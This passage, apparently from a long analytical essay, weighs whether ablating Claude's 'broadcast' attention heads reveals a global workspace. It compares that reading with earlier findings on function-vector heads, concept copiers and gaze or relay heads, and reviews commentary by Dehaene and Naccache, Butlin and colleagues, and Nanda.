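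The 5% figure for ordinary prediction is also a limited guide to long answers. On a fixed document, a changed prediction doesn't affect later ones, because each prediction starts from the original text. When Claude writes freely, each new token becomes part of the text it continues. If it always chose its top prediction and the changes were spread evenly, a response would diverge from the unablated one after about 20 tokens with the broadcast heads off, and after about 50 with random heads off. Responses in the random-head control therefore diverge too, but their score is unchanged, which suggests that divergence alone doesn't lower the score.

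### The argument in premises

The case that the ablation exposes a workspace can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Gurnee and colleagues chose the heads from their weights alone, by how strongly and faithfully they copy J-lens vectors.
2. Removing those heads disturbs the contents of the J-space, and does so more than removing random heads.
3. Behaviours that need those contents at later positions fail without the heads.
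4. Fluent prediction of ordinary text survives.
5. Therefore the heads relay the contents of a shared store, which report and related behaviours draw on and which routine prediction largely bypasses.

The selection procedure supports premise 1. The researchers did not choose the heads by their effect on behaviour, so the behavioural results test a prediction. If they had searched for the heads that matter most to injected-thought reports, they would probably have found some in any model capable of such reports. However, the procedure used J-lens vectors as well as the weights, and these vectors are by construction directions that affect what the model says. Some effect on verbal report was therefore likely from the start, but the construction did not guarantee that reports would nearly disappear while ordinary prediction stayed largely the same.

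The J-lens token counts support premise 2. Ablating the broadcast heads displaces between four and five more tokens out of 25 than ablating random heads does.

Premise 3 requires evidence that a behaviour uses J-space content and that this content comes from an earlier position. The main support is the injected-thought test. Its experiments that split each concept into two parts provide evidence that the behaviour uses J-space content, and injecting the concept only in the user's message ensures that the content comes from an earlier position. The experiential language score gives weaker support, because J-space ablation shows that experiential language uses J-space content, but Gurnee and colleagues do not show that the content has to come from earlier in the text.

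The small change in next-token predictions supports premise 4. It is also evidence against the view that these heads are important to everything the model does, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether random heads are an adequate control.

The results rule out two simple alternatives. If Claude spread nameable content thinly across all its heads, removing 1% of the heads in the workspace layers should have made little difference to its reports. If fluent text depended heavily on what these heads carry, removing them should have harmed prediction much more than it did. The ablation impaired report and largely spared practised performance, which is what global workspace theory predicts for damage to a workspace.

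The ablation covered only two uses of the store's contents, so the conclusion that the store is shared needs further support. Gurnee and colleagues draw that support from another experiment, in which they gave Claude prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and replaced the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way each time. Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic points out that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap should have changed at most one answer.

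The evidence for sharing is strong for countries but much weaker for some other concepts. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the new item's answer the top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for numbers. It failed most often where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors for number words do not match.

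A global workspace should also have limited capacity, and the evidence for this again comes from outside the ablation. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the J-lens readouts at any comma across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When the words were related, as in a long list of animals, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few items, including animals Claude had not yet read. The researchers interpret this as the model representing the category through its members.

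The broadcast-head ablation is one part of a longer argument: it supports the claim that nameable content travels between positions through specialised heads, and adds to the evidence that verbal report depends on that content. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the structure resembles the brain's workspace mainly in function and only partly in architecture. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe it as having "several points of close similarity" to the human workspace. Their commentary is not fully independent of the research, because they discussed it with the project's supervisor, Jack Lindsey, while it was under way, and it changed partly in response to their questions.

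### Behaviours outside the ablation

Apart from next-token prediction, Gurnee and colleagues report the effect of broadcast-head ablation on only two behaviours. They ran the fourteen-task battery with J-space ablation but give no corresponding results for the heads. They also give no head-ablation results for several experiments in which Claude forms the relevant concept itself, some of which would test the relay more naturally than an injected vector does.

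In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers. The instruction comes earlier in the text, so attention has to carry information forward from it. If the broadcast heads do this, switching them off should weaken "orange" in the readout while Claude still copies the sentence correctly.

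Ablating the broadcast heads while Claude writes rhymes could similarly show whether a plan reaches later words through those heads. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude had "fight" in its J-space at the start of the next line and then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so a plan held at the start of a line seems to shape words several positions later.

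The relay hypothesis makes a less definite prediction for the question about the animal that spins webs. Claude may identify the spider and recall its eight legs at the same position, in which case it doesn't need to send "spider" to another position. A correct answer with the broadcast heads off would therefore not count against the hypothesis.

The existing results compare reports of an artificial injection with predictions on unrelated documents, so the two behaviours differ in content and setting as well as in whether they should need a workspace. A closer test of selectivity would make report and routine use depend on the same piece of information. In another experiment, the researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Running both tasks with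 the broadcast heads off would show whether report fails while routine use survives.

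## The case that these are ordinary concept-carrying heads

Before the study of Claude, researchers had found several small sets of heads that carry content between token positions. Disabling such a set can ruin performance on some tasks but not others, and the researchers explained this without a workspace. On the deflationary reading, the broadcast heads are another such set.

This reading easily explains the main result. The injected concept sits in the user's message and the answer has to name it later, so removing heads that copy concepts should ruin the report. Most next-token predictions don't depend on fetching a concept from far back, so the ablation should affect them little. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the same contrast as evidence for a larger claim, that one store of limited capacity supplies many different processes. A model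 could have heads that copy concepts well without such a store.

### Heads that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, after several pairs of opposites, it answers a new word with its opposite. They recorded each head's average output at the last token of such prompts. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the heads' average outputs one at a time. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer across many tasks.

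In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they kept the ten highest scorers. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads h

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network made GPT-J perform the task with no examples in the prompt. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where the researchers used 100 of 5,120 heads, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began by asking what a word means, it gave the opposite in 55.2% of cases with the vector and 1.5% without it.

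These experiments show that a few heads' outputs are enough to trigger a task, but it takes an ablation to show whether the model fails without those heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored heads in the same way over 37 tasks and argued that function-vector heads are mainly responsible for a model's ability to learn from examples. But Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some of these heads work against the task, and that zeroing them raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Ablating the whole set therefore measures a net effect, which can hide opposite contributions from individual heads.

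Hendel and colleagues (2023) described a related idea, the task vector, at about the same time in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. A task vector is the model's hidden state at the last token of a prompt such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →". It condenses the examples into one vector, but the heads that assembled it can't be identified from the vector alone. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors also form in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data, which suggests that they are a general product of attention. The mechanism behind them remains poorly understood. But if small models form compact vectors that control what happens later in a text, finding such vectors in Claude is weak evidence for a workspace.

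### Two routes for copying

The heads that most resemble the broadcast heads come from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Copying token by token can repeat a string, but it does not explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy whole words.

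The idea of two routes comes from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that leads directly to a word's meaning. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could still get a word's approximate meaning but could no longer read its letters.

To find the heads that copy words, the researchers wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens ends in a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then repeat, followed by "w". In a corrupted version of the prompt, they replaced everything in the first half with other random tokens, leaving nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the clean prompt, at the last random token before the second "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. They then measured how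 much this raised the probability of "ax" one position later. The token right after the insertion point was "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries information about more than the next token.

Writing c₂ for the second token of a word, the concept copying score of a head h is

concept(h) = mean over words of [ P(c₂ with h's output inserted) − P(c₂) ]

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the very next one, r₁:

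token(h) = mean over random strings of [ P(r₁ with h's output inserted) − P(r₁) ]

Feucht and colleagues computed both scores for every head in four open models, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads ranked near the top on both. To check that concept copiers don't just copy several tokens in a row, they also measured the effect on the second token of a random string, and the largest effects were at least three times smaller. When the next word has several tokens, as "windowpane" does, token copiers attend to its first token and concept copiers to its last, where earlier research suggests that models store a word's meaning.

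The scores for single heads are tiny. The best concept copier in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the right token by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as the next head. The ablations are more informative because they remove many heads at once. The researchers gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list, such as the English translations, and the model had to supply the tenth item of the second list. They replaced the outputs of the top concept copiers or the top token copiers with those heads' average outputs over ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the two ablations produced opposite patterns.

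| Task | Concept copiers off | Token copiers off |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Changing words to capitals | Little change | Little change |

The model can copy English words by either route, so it can still copy them after losing one. With 32 token copiers off, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. When asked to repeat a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

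This is a double dissociation, a stronger result than the single dissociation in Claude. Feucht and colleagues explain it by two ways of copying, with no shared store and no competition for entry. Without the concept route, the model loses tasks that require using a word's meaning but keeps those that need only its surface form, much as Claude without its broadcast heads loses reports but keeps most ordinary predictions.

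### Where the separation weakens

In Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token copiers also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they point out that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may not have fully separated. Conversely, ablating OLMo-2-7b's concept copiers damaged its copying of nonsense tokens. The highest-ranked token copiers and concept copiers overlapped more in these two models than in the Llama models. Some of OLMo's best concept copiers had scored highly as token copiers earlier in training, which suggests that token copiers can develop into concept copiers.

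Word length also matters, because copying a single-token word is hard to tell apart from copying its token. In Llama-2-7b, the ablations separated the tasks less clearly for such words. Each J-lens vector stands for a single token, so the broadcast heads were selected using the words for which the distinction is weakest. Some of these heads might be token copiers, which would weaken the workspace reading because repeating a token verbatim is a routine operation. Having Claude copy nonsense strings with its broadcast heads ablated would test this directly.

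### The same damage from different heads

Feucht and colleagues also compared concept copiers with function-vector heads. Ablating either set harms translation, but patching shows that they do different jobs. The researchers recorded the outputs of the concept copiers while Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", which shows that the inserted outputs changed the meaning but not the output language.

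Function-vector heads did the reverse. Moving their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model give the German word's meaning in English. However, moving them from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. Where the switch did work, the function-vector heads supplied the language and the concept-carrying heads supplied the word. A translation needs both, so removing either set of heads ruins it.

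The same ambiguity affects the injected-thought test. Claude's reports could fail because the broadcast heads no longer deliver the concept, or no longer deliver something else the report requires, such as the context that specifies what to fill in. Either failure would lower the rate of correct answers. Researchers could distinguish them by recording the broadcast heads' outputs in a run with one injected concept, inserting those outputs into a run with another, and checking which concept Claude names.

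### Heads that fetch facts and image regions

Retrieval heads are the small share of heads that a model relies on to find facts in a long document. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues asked whether each kind of fact has its own retrieval heads. They built eight fact-finding tasks from companies' annual reports and ranked the heads of three open models separately for each task. Then they ablated the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, accuracy fell broadly across the tasks, so they appear to share a pool of heads. This pool resembles a common resource, but all eight tasks involve looking something up in the same type of document.

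Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, provide the example that Gurnee and colleagues themselves mention. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, showed strips of six comic panels to Qwen3-VL-8B and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is the average attention it gives to the panel in question:

gaze(h) = (1/6) Σ A(k, k), summed over panels k = 1 to 6

Here A(k, j) is the attention that the head gives to panel j when the question concerns panel k. The top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads lie mostly between layers 20 and 28 of 36. When Gandikota and Bau asked the model to describe every panel in order, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. The researchers then forced these heads to attend to one chosen panel while the model answered a question that didn't specify a panel. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases,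 against 16.7% by chance. Redirecting random heads had no such effect, and redirecting every head produced gibberish.

Redirecting the heads shows that they can determine the answer, but not what the model loses when they are ablated. The finding also depends on the model, since Gandikota and Bau found no comparable heads in some model families. However, *Inherited Heads* (2026) could not reproduce a reported absence of such heads in one model, Bunny.

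A follow-up on the same Qwen model, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the Claude experiment. The researchers showed the model strips in which every panel contains a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as which letter is inside the star. They traced the answer through three groups of heads. Binding heads match the word "star" to the right panel and store a pointer to that panel at the word's position. Relay heads copy the pointer to the position where the answer begins. Gaze heads then use it to find the panel in the image and retrieve the letter. At the position where the answer begins, the researchers blocked 16 relay heads, 1.4% of the total, from reading the text tokens. The model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers in the same way.

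This drop is steeper than the fall in Claude's thought reports, and removing random heads has just as little effect. But the relay heads carry a location in an image, and a chain of specialised heads can explain the result. A workspace is therefore not the only possible explanation when a model loses a behaviour after about 1% of its heads are removed but keeps it when random heads are removed instead. Such a loss shows that the information had few routes to the place where it was used.

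### Private channels and public ones

The architecture makes narrow routes of this sort likely. Each head writes into only a small subspace of the residual stream. A later head that reads from the same subspace picks up what was written there, while components that read from other directions are barely affected. Interpretability researchers call such a route a low-rank channel. A model could contain hundreds of these channels, each linking a few heads, and cutting one would harm only the tasks that use it.

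Suppose a head writes a vector w of length 1, and a later component responds in proportion to the overlap between w and its reading direction u, also of length 1. If u points the same way as w, the overlap is 1. For a random u in a stream of 8,192 dimensions, the overlap is typically about 1/√8192, or 0.011, in size. The vector is present in the stream at that position for every later layer, but any component that training has not aligned with it barely responds.

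A channel and a workspace differ in how many components read the message, and ablating the components that write it does not show how many read it. J-lens vectors connect to many neurons in the middle layers, which fits a format that many components can read better than it fits a private channel. Part of this breadth may come from how the lens is built, but we would not expect it from low-rank channels between a few heads alone.

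### The workspace side's reply

Gurnee and colleagues describe the earlier findings as partial observations of the same structure. In their account, a small number of heads at similar depths to the broadcast heads carry function and task vectors, and these vectors are readable as words, like the contents of the J-space. They suggest more tentatively that gaze heads may play a similar role in vision-language models. If they are right, each earlier study used one task to find the heads that relay the workspace's contents, and named them after that task.

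The broadcast heads lie at broadly similar depths to the heads found in other models. Most broadcast heads are between about 38% and 65% of the way through Claude. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the binding heads lie at roughly 42–58% of the depth, the relay heads mostly at 53–64% and the gaze heads at 56–78%. The best concept copier in Llama-2-7b is in layer 14 of 32, and the function-vector heads in GPT-J cluster in the early-middle layers. However, the range for Claude covers more than a quarter of the network, so unrelated sets of middle-layer heads would often match this well.

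Function vectors are only partly readable as words. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector often encodes a task's possible output words, but that those words were not enough to rebuild a working vector. Function-vector heads must therefore also carry information that a list of top words misses.

The reply gets better support from Feucht and colleagues, who found that in both Llama models the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function-vector score, by a wide margin. The two scores are weakly positively correlated across all four models. A common relay would produce one head that leads in both roles. The patching experiments count against a single relay because the two sets of heads, each taken as a whole, carry different things. However, different heads could still deliver different contents of one store.

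That flexibility is also a weakness, because if any group of middle-layer heads can count as a partial view of the workspace, regardless of what it carries or which task it serves, then finding a new group could never count against the theory. Defenders of the theory need a prediction that does not also follow from the deflationary reading.

### What would separate the readings

Researchers could usefully check how many of an open model's broadcast heads, selected from the weights, also rank among its top concept copiers or function-vector heads. In Llama-2-7b, layers at the same relative depth as Claude's workspace would contain about 544 heads, so taking the top 1% would give five broadcast heads. Feucht and colleagues got the strongest change of meaning by patching 80 concept copiers. Even if all 80 were in those layers, on average fewer than one of the five broadcast heads would be among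 them by chance. Four or more would be among them only about twice in a thousand random draws, so an overlap of four would be hard to attribute to chance.

Comparing short lists of heads can mislead, because the lists can change greatly with the ranking method. Gandikota and Bau compared their gaze heads with two earlier selections of heads that attend to images. The three top-ten lists were nearly disjoint, and only 13 heads appeared in all three top-hundred lists. The highest-ranked heads may also be only some of the heads that do a job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that induction heads belong to larger communities, and that in the bigger GPT-2 models other heads compensate when the top five are removed. Two sets could therefore share no top-ranked heads and still belong to one system, so the comparison should extend to longer lists.

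High overlap would also leave the main question open. A deflationist would conclude that broadcast heads are just concept copiers, while a workspace theorist would conclude that concept copiers act as relays in a workspace. Low overlap would weaken the reply more, because the earlier findings could no longer count as observations of the same heads.

The more decisive question is whether one set of heads serves many unrelated tasks. Researchers could test this by extending the design that Anand and colleagues used for annual reports to a wider range of tasks, such as translating a word, learning a rule from examples, naming an injected concept, answering a two-step question and describing part of an image. They would rank the heads for each task separately, ablate each set in turn and measure performance on every task after each ablation. If the workspace reading is right, ablating the set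 found with one flexible task should impair the others, and ablating the broadcast heads, which were not chosen for any task, should impair all of them. If the deflationary reading is right, ablating each set should mainly impair its own task and closely related ones.

Existing results cover parts of this grid. Concept copiers matter for translation, synonyms and antonyms, but all three involve retrieving a word by its meaning. Function-vector heads contribute to dozens of tasks, but all of them use a prompt with examples. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the heads that match a shape to its panel also match a colour to its panel and help the model keep its place in a list of answers. These tasks are more varied, but they still involve finding things in an image. Each set of heads serves more than one task, but no one has yet shown that any of them serves tasks as different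 as translation and reporting an injected thought.

No known study compares broadcast heads with any of these sets head by head, or tests one of the sets across such unrelated tasks. Outside researchers can't run either experiment in Claude because its weights are not public, but they could run both in open models, for which J-lens readouts already exist.

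## The case that relaying between tokens is not a global workspace

Suppose the broadcast heads relay nameable content, and Claude's reports fail after ablation because that content no longer reaches later positions. Claude might still have no global workspace, because heads can relay content between tokens without the mechanisms that global workspace theory describes. In that theory, contents compete for a small store, the winner goes out to many specialised processors at once, and feedback loops keep it active.

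Anthropic invited three outside responses to the study of Claude and published them together. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Changeux, wrote one. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third. All three responses treat the J-space as an important finding, but they differ on whether it amounts to a workspace.

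### What Dehaene and Naccache accept

In 2017 Dehaene and two colleagues proposed that a conscious machine would need both global availability and self-monitoring. Global availability is the capacity to select a piece of information for deeper and more flexible processing, and self-monitoring is the capacity to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache find clear signs of global availability in Claude and preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

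They list five parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace:

- Claude can report what the J-space contains.
- The J-space has a limited capacity, and most information stays outside it.
- J-lens vectors connect to many circuits before and after them, much as workspace neurons reach across the brain.
- One representation can serve many different computations.
- Deliberate reasoning depends on the J-space, while automatic processing runs outside it.

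The parallel about report is weak evidence, because the J-lens was designed to find reportable content. A stronger example is that language models count the characters in a line, which helps them predict where it ends. In ordinary text this count stays out of the J-space, but it enters when a task requires the model to use it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with information passing from automatic processing into conscious access. Their case relies on this kind of evidence, along with concept swaps and J-space ablation, rather than on the broadcast heads.

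### The limits they name and the tests they propose

The first limit Dehaene and Naccache discuss concerns ignition. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity changes suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and settles into a sustained, widespread state. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness produces this state on some trials and only a brief local response on others. Dehaene and Naccache think Gurnee and colleagues have not fully demonstrated anything equivalent in Claude.

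They also point out that an estimate of 25 active concepts far exceeds the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, though several tokens may describe one idea. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, which the J-space lacks, but they consider this largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest looking for ignition by showing a multimodal model an image at gradually increasing contrast. Early layers should respond in proportion to the contrast, while the J-space should switch on abruptly. Near the threshold, its activation should be high on some runs and low on others, and seldom in between. A transformer computes the same activations for the same input, so researchers would have to add noise or vary the prompt slightly to get a spread of responses.

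Three of their other proposals come from experiments on human and animal consciousness:

- **The local-global test.** A person hears a sequence such as AAAAB many times. The final B breaks the local pattern of repeated As but fits the rule for the whole sequence. The brain can track local patterns even in sleep or coma, whereas tracking the global rule depends on consciousness.
- **Trace conditioning.** An animal learns to link a signal to a later event. If the two overlap in time, it can learn this without conscious access, but a gap of a second or two makes conscious access necessary.
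- **The inclusion/exclusion test.** A person must either give an answer that comes to mind automatically or deliberately avoid it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted trace conditioning for language models. In his version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, J-space ablation impaired prediction of the last word at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. An induction head can predict an adjacent word by finding the earlier "violin" and copying the word that followed it. The model needs another way to connect the words when there is a gap, but a specialised relay could do this without a workspace.

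The result of the inclusion/exclusion test is harder to explain by a relay alone. Claude read a passage that implied a concept and had to name either that concept or something else of the same kind. For example, a passage about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France. Ablating the concept's J-lens vector in late workspace layers made Claude less likely to name the concept under both instructions. Ablating it in early workspace layers left Claude's ability to name the concept almost unchanged, but made Claude fail to avoid it about five times as often when told to name something else. This suggests that the early J-space helps control the response as well as pass a word along. However, the researchers ablated concept vectors, not heads, so the result does not show what part the broadcast heads play in that control.

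### Copying to later positions and broadcasting to processors

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that Claude has a privileged set, meaning that some of its representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The second is that it has a privileged stream, which is a privileged set held together by shared mechanisms, such as those for entry or delivery. The strongest is that it has a full workspace, which is a stream that also connects specialised modules, has limited capacity, broadcasts to all modules, and selects new contents partly according to what it already holds. They find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream. They do not object to Anthropic's use of "global workspace", but they think it means something different from the workspace of the traditional theory.

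They are interested in the broadcast heads mainly as a possible shared mechanism. They say this is the kind of evidence they would want for a stream, but they consider it inconclusive because the published scores are averages. An average can't distinguish a head that covers only a fragment of the J-space from one that covers all of it with imperfect fidelity. For example, a head would score 0.5 on label preservation if it ranked the right concept first for half the words and very low for the rest, but also if it ranked the right concept second for every word.

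The ablation partly addresses this concern. Across 100 injected concepts, switching off the heads removed about five sixths of correct reports. If the whole set of heads served only a small part of the J-space, the model should still have reported most other concepts correctly. Individual heads could still specialise in different concepts.

The ablation provides much less evidence about which parts of the model receive the content, because an injected-thought report uses the concept only to name it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they do "not provide evidence that non-J-space processing consists of clearly encapsulated modules". Butlin and colleagues point out that, without modules, it is unclear what broadcasting to all modules would mean.

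Gurnee and colleagues claim mainly a similarity of function, so their argument doesn't require modules in the traditional sense. In their account, a common format lets the model write an intermediate result once so that many circuits can read it. Those circuits lie in later layers and, through attention, at later positions.

Evidence that many computations use the same content comes from experiments other than the head ablation. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the J-lens to vision-language models. In one example, they showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Irish flag and replaced the components of its activations that represented Ireland with those for Tunisia. Four of the model's six answers changed to the Tunisian ones, including the capital (Tunis) and the currency code (TND), but the internet domain and the calling code did not.

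In another experiment, Huang and Wang replaced flags with a grey image, which made the model fail to name the capital, and then restored only the country components. This recovered about 85% of correct answers, so the components were usually sufficient. They were also necessary in only 15% of cases, meaning that replacing them in a normal run ruined the answer. Several computations can therefore draw on one concept, but they often have another source for the same information. Huang and Wang acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism that would broadcast the concept.

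Attention also differs from broadcasting because a workspace sends out its contents without a request, whereas an attention head moves content from an earlier position only to the extent that the later position attends to it. In this respect, attention is more like a lookup. The broadcast heads were selected without regard to where they attend, so they could deliver concepts widely or only to the places where those concepts are needed.

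### One pass without a loop

In the brain, recurrent loops between regions sustain the workspace's contents and amplify activity in the circuits that first extracted them. A transformer runs each layer only once per token, which Dehaene and Naccache regard as a key difference. They add that a model with no activity of its own between inputs cannot reproduce the spontaneous brain dynamics that sleep, anaesthesia and injury disrupt.

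They also give two reasons why the difference may matter less than it seems. First, successive layers can play part of the role that successive moments play in the brain. When Claude computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depth. Second, a model generating text feeds each new token back into its input, which creates a loop from one pass to the next.

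Depth can replace recurrence only for a limited number of steps, because a model has a fixed number of layers. Nanda cites two- or three-step arithmetic as the kind of reasoning that frontier models can do in one pass. Claude could do the later steps of such a calculation at one position, without the broadcast heads, as with the question about the animal that spins webs.

Heads are also restricted because each one reads earlier positions' residual streams only at its own layer. Content that Claude works out at 70% of its depth can therefore reach later positions only at about that depth or later. To use it in an earlier layer, the model has to write a token that expresses it, which enters at the bottom of the next pass. Most broadcast heads are early enough that at least a third of the network can still use what they deliver, but none of them can strengthen the representation in the layers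 that produced it.

However, a transformer has less need for loops to keep content available. Activations at earlier positions remain accessible to attention, so a later position can retrieve a concept many tokens after the model formed it. Whether this storage can stand in for sustained activity depends on whether recurrence defines a workspace or is only the brain's way of building one, and ablating heads cannot settle that question.

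### Whether contents compete for entry

Competition is easier to test. In humans, attending to one thing can hide another or delay its perception by hundreds of milliseconds. Huang and Wang describe a 2003 simulation by Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux in which the first of two visual targets shown in quick succession could prevent the second from triggering ignition. A limited-capacity workspace should show this kind of interference even between unrelated contents.

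Gurnee and colleagues added two relevant results after Dehaene and Naccache had drafted their response. In one, they blended two countries' input vectors, and activations in the workspace layers settled on one country or the other. This resembles an all-or-none choice between two readings of the same word, but it doesn't show that one thought excludes an unrelated one. In the other, Claude did somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache take both results as signs of limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues report some competition and leave open whether it amounts to ignition.

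The broadcast heads have no obvious place for concepts to compete. Because their OV circuits are linear, two concepts held at the same earlier position, such as "lightning" and "Paris", do not block each other. Earlier positions do compete for attention, since each head's weights at a position add up to 1, but this happens in every attention head. A concept could affect whether it is relayed only if the J-space influenced where heads attend, and the composition scores for the query and key weights suggest that any such influence is modest.

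Butlin and colleagues also note that the J-lens misses concepts that take several tokens, so it could make a workspace's capacity look smaller than it is. They add that no one has yet explained how information enters the J-space.

### Selective access in vision-language models

Huang and Wang looked for selection more directly. They chose 100 photographs, each with three visible objects, and wrote a question for each object that identified it without naming it. At every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B's language decoder, they compared the J-lens ranks of the three names at the last position before the answer. Their measure, selective sensitivity, is

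S(ℓ) = share of images where, at layer ℓ, the requested object ranks above the other two for all three questions

A readout that did not depend on the question would score zero, because it would rank the same object first every time. Random ranking would succeed for about one image in 27, or 4%.

Selective sensitivity stayed near zero in the early decoder layers and rose sharply within the layers that Huang and Wang identified as the workspace. When they replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, the rise was much smaller, so clues in the question cannot explain most of the effect. They found the same pattern in nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families.

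However, the requested object is also the answer, so its name might rise in the ranking because the model is preparing to say it. In the same nine models, the final predicted token also becomes readable mainly within the estimated workspace. Two examples suggest that preparing the answer is not the full explanation. With a picture of a blue cup and a yellow book, a question about the object on the left made "blue" more readable across much of the workspace, although it did not ask about colour. An instruction to ignore the book made "book" less readable, while the model's answer remained "cup". Each example uses a single image, so it does not show how common the effect is.

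The location of the effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and Wang set the boundaries of the workspace partly from the readouts. A change in ranking does not show that one concept displaced another, because "book" can fall in the ranking without weakening if "cup" becomes stronger.

Huang and Wang connected a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model and trained only the part between them. Early in training, both "cup" and "book" became more readable, but "book" ranked higher whichever object the question asked about. The question began to clearly affect the ranking only after 1,000 steps. This result also comes from one image, but it suggests that a concept can appear in a J-lens readout before the model has learned to select it.

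The study is therefore evidence of selection according to the task, which a workspace requires, but not of competition for limited room. Huang and Wang did not ablate attention heads in these selection tests, so their results do not show whether anything like the broadcast heads does the selecting.

### Working memory as a better description

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, the blogger izaktait argues that the J-space is a working memory, which holds information while the model processes it. On this view, a workspace needs parallel units that submit competing contents and then receive the winning content back for another round. A standard transformer has neither the units nor the return path. Its layers do the processing, and the J-lens shows what information stays available from one layer to the next.

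Nanda uses the same term for different reasons. He argues that any model that solves a problem in several steps must store the intermediate results, and that only the residual stream can carry them between layers. If many circuits produce and use a concept, giving it one consistent direction is efficient. After reading "Michael Jordan", for example, a model recalls basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which will be useful, and later positions retrieve the relevant ones. A result that only one circuit uses may not need the shared direction. Nanda finds the evidence for such a store compelling, and his team reproduced several main findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, though their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. He takes no strong position on whether the store resembles a global workspace.

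Working memory describes the broadcast heads well. They fetch stored content for later use, as the injected-thought test requires. This description also explains the damage from ablating them without assuming modules, ignition or competition. But izaktait's argument from recurrence applies to working memory too, since many accounts of human working memory rely on sustained neural activity. If a transformer can have a working memory without such activity, the absence of recurrence alone does not rule out a workspace in the functional sense that Gurnee and colleagues intend.

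### What each side would predict from the heads

Both sides expect reports to fail when the broadcast heads are off, and both accept that a single pass has no loop. They make different predictions about how widely the model relies on the heads and whether contents compete to pass through them.

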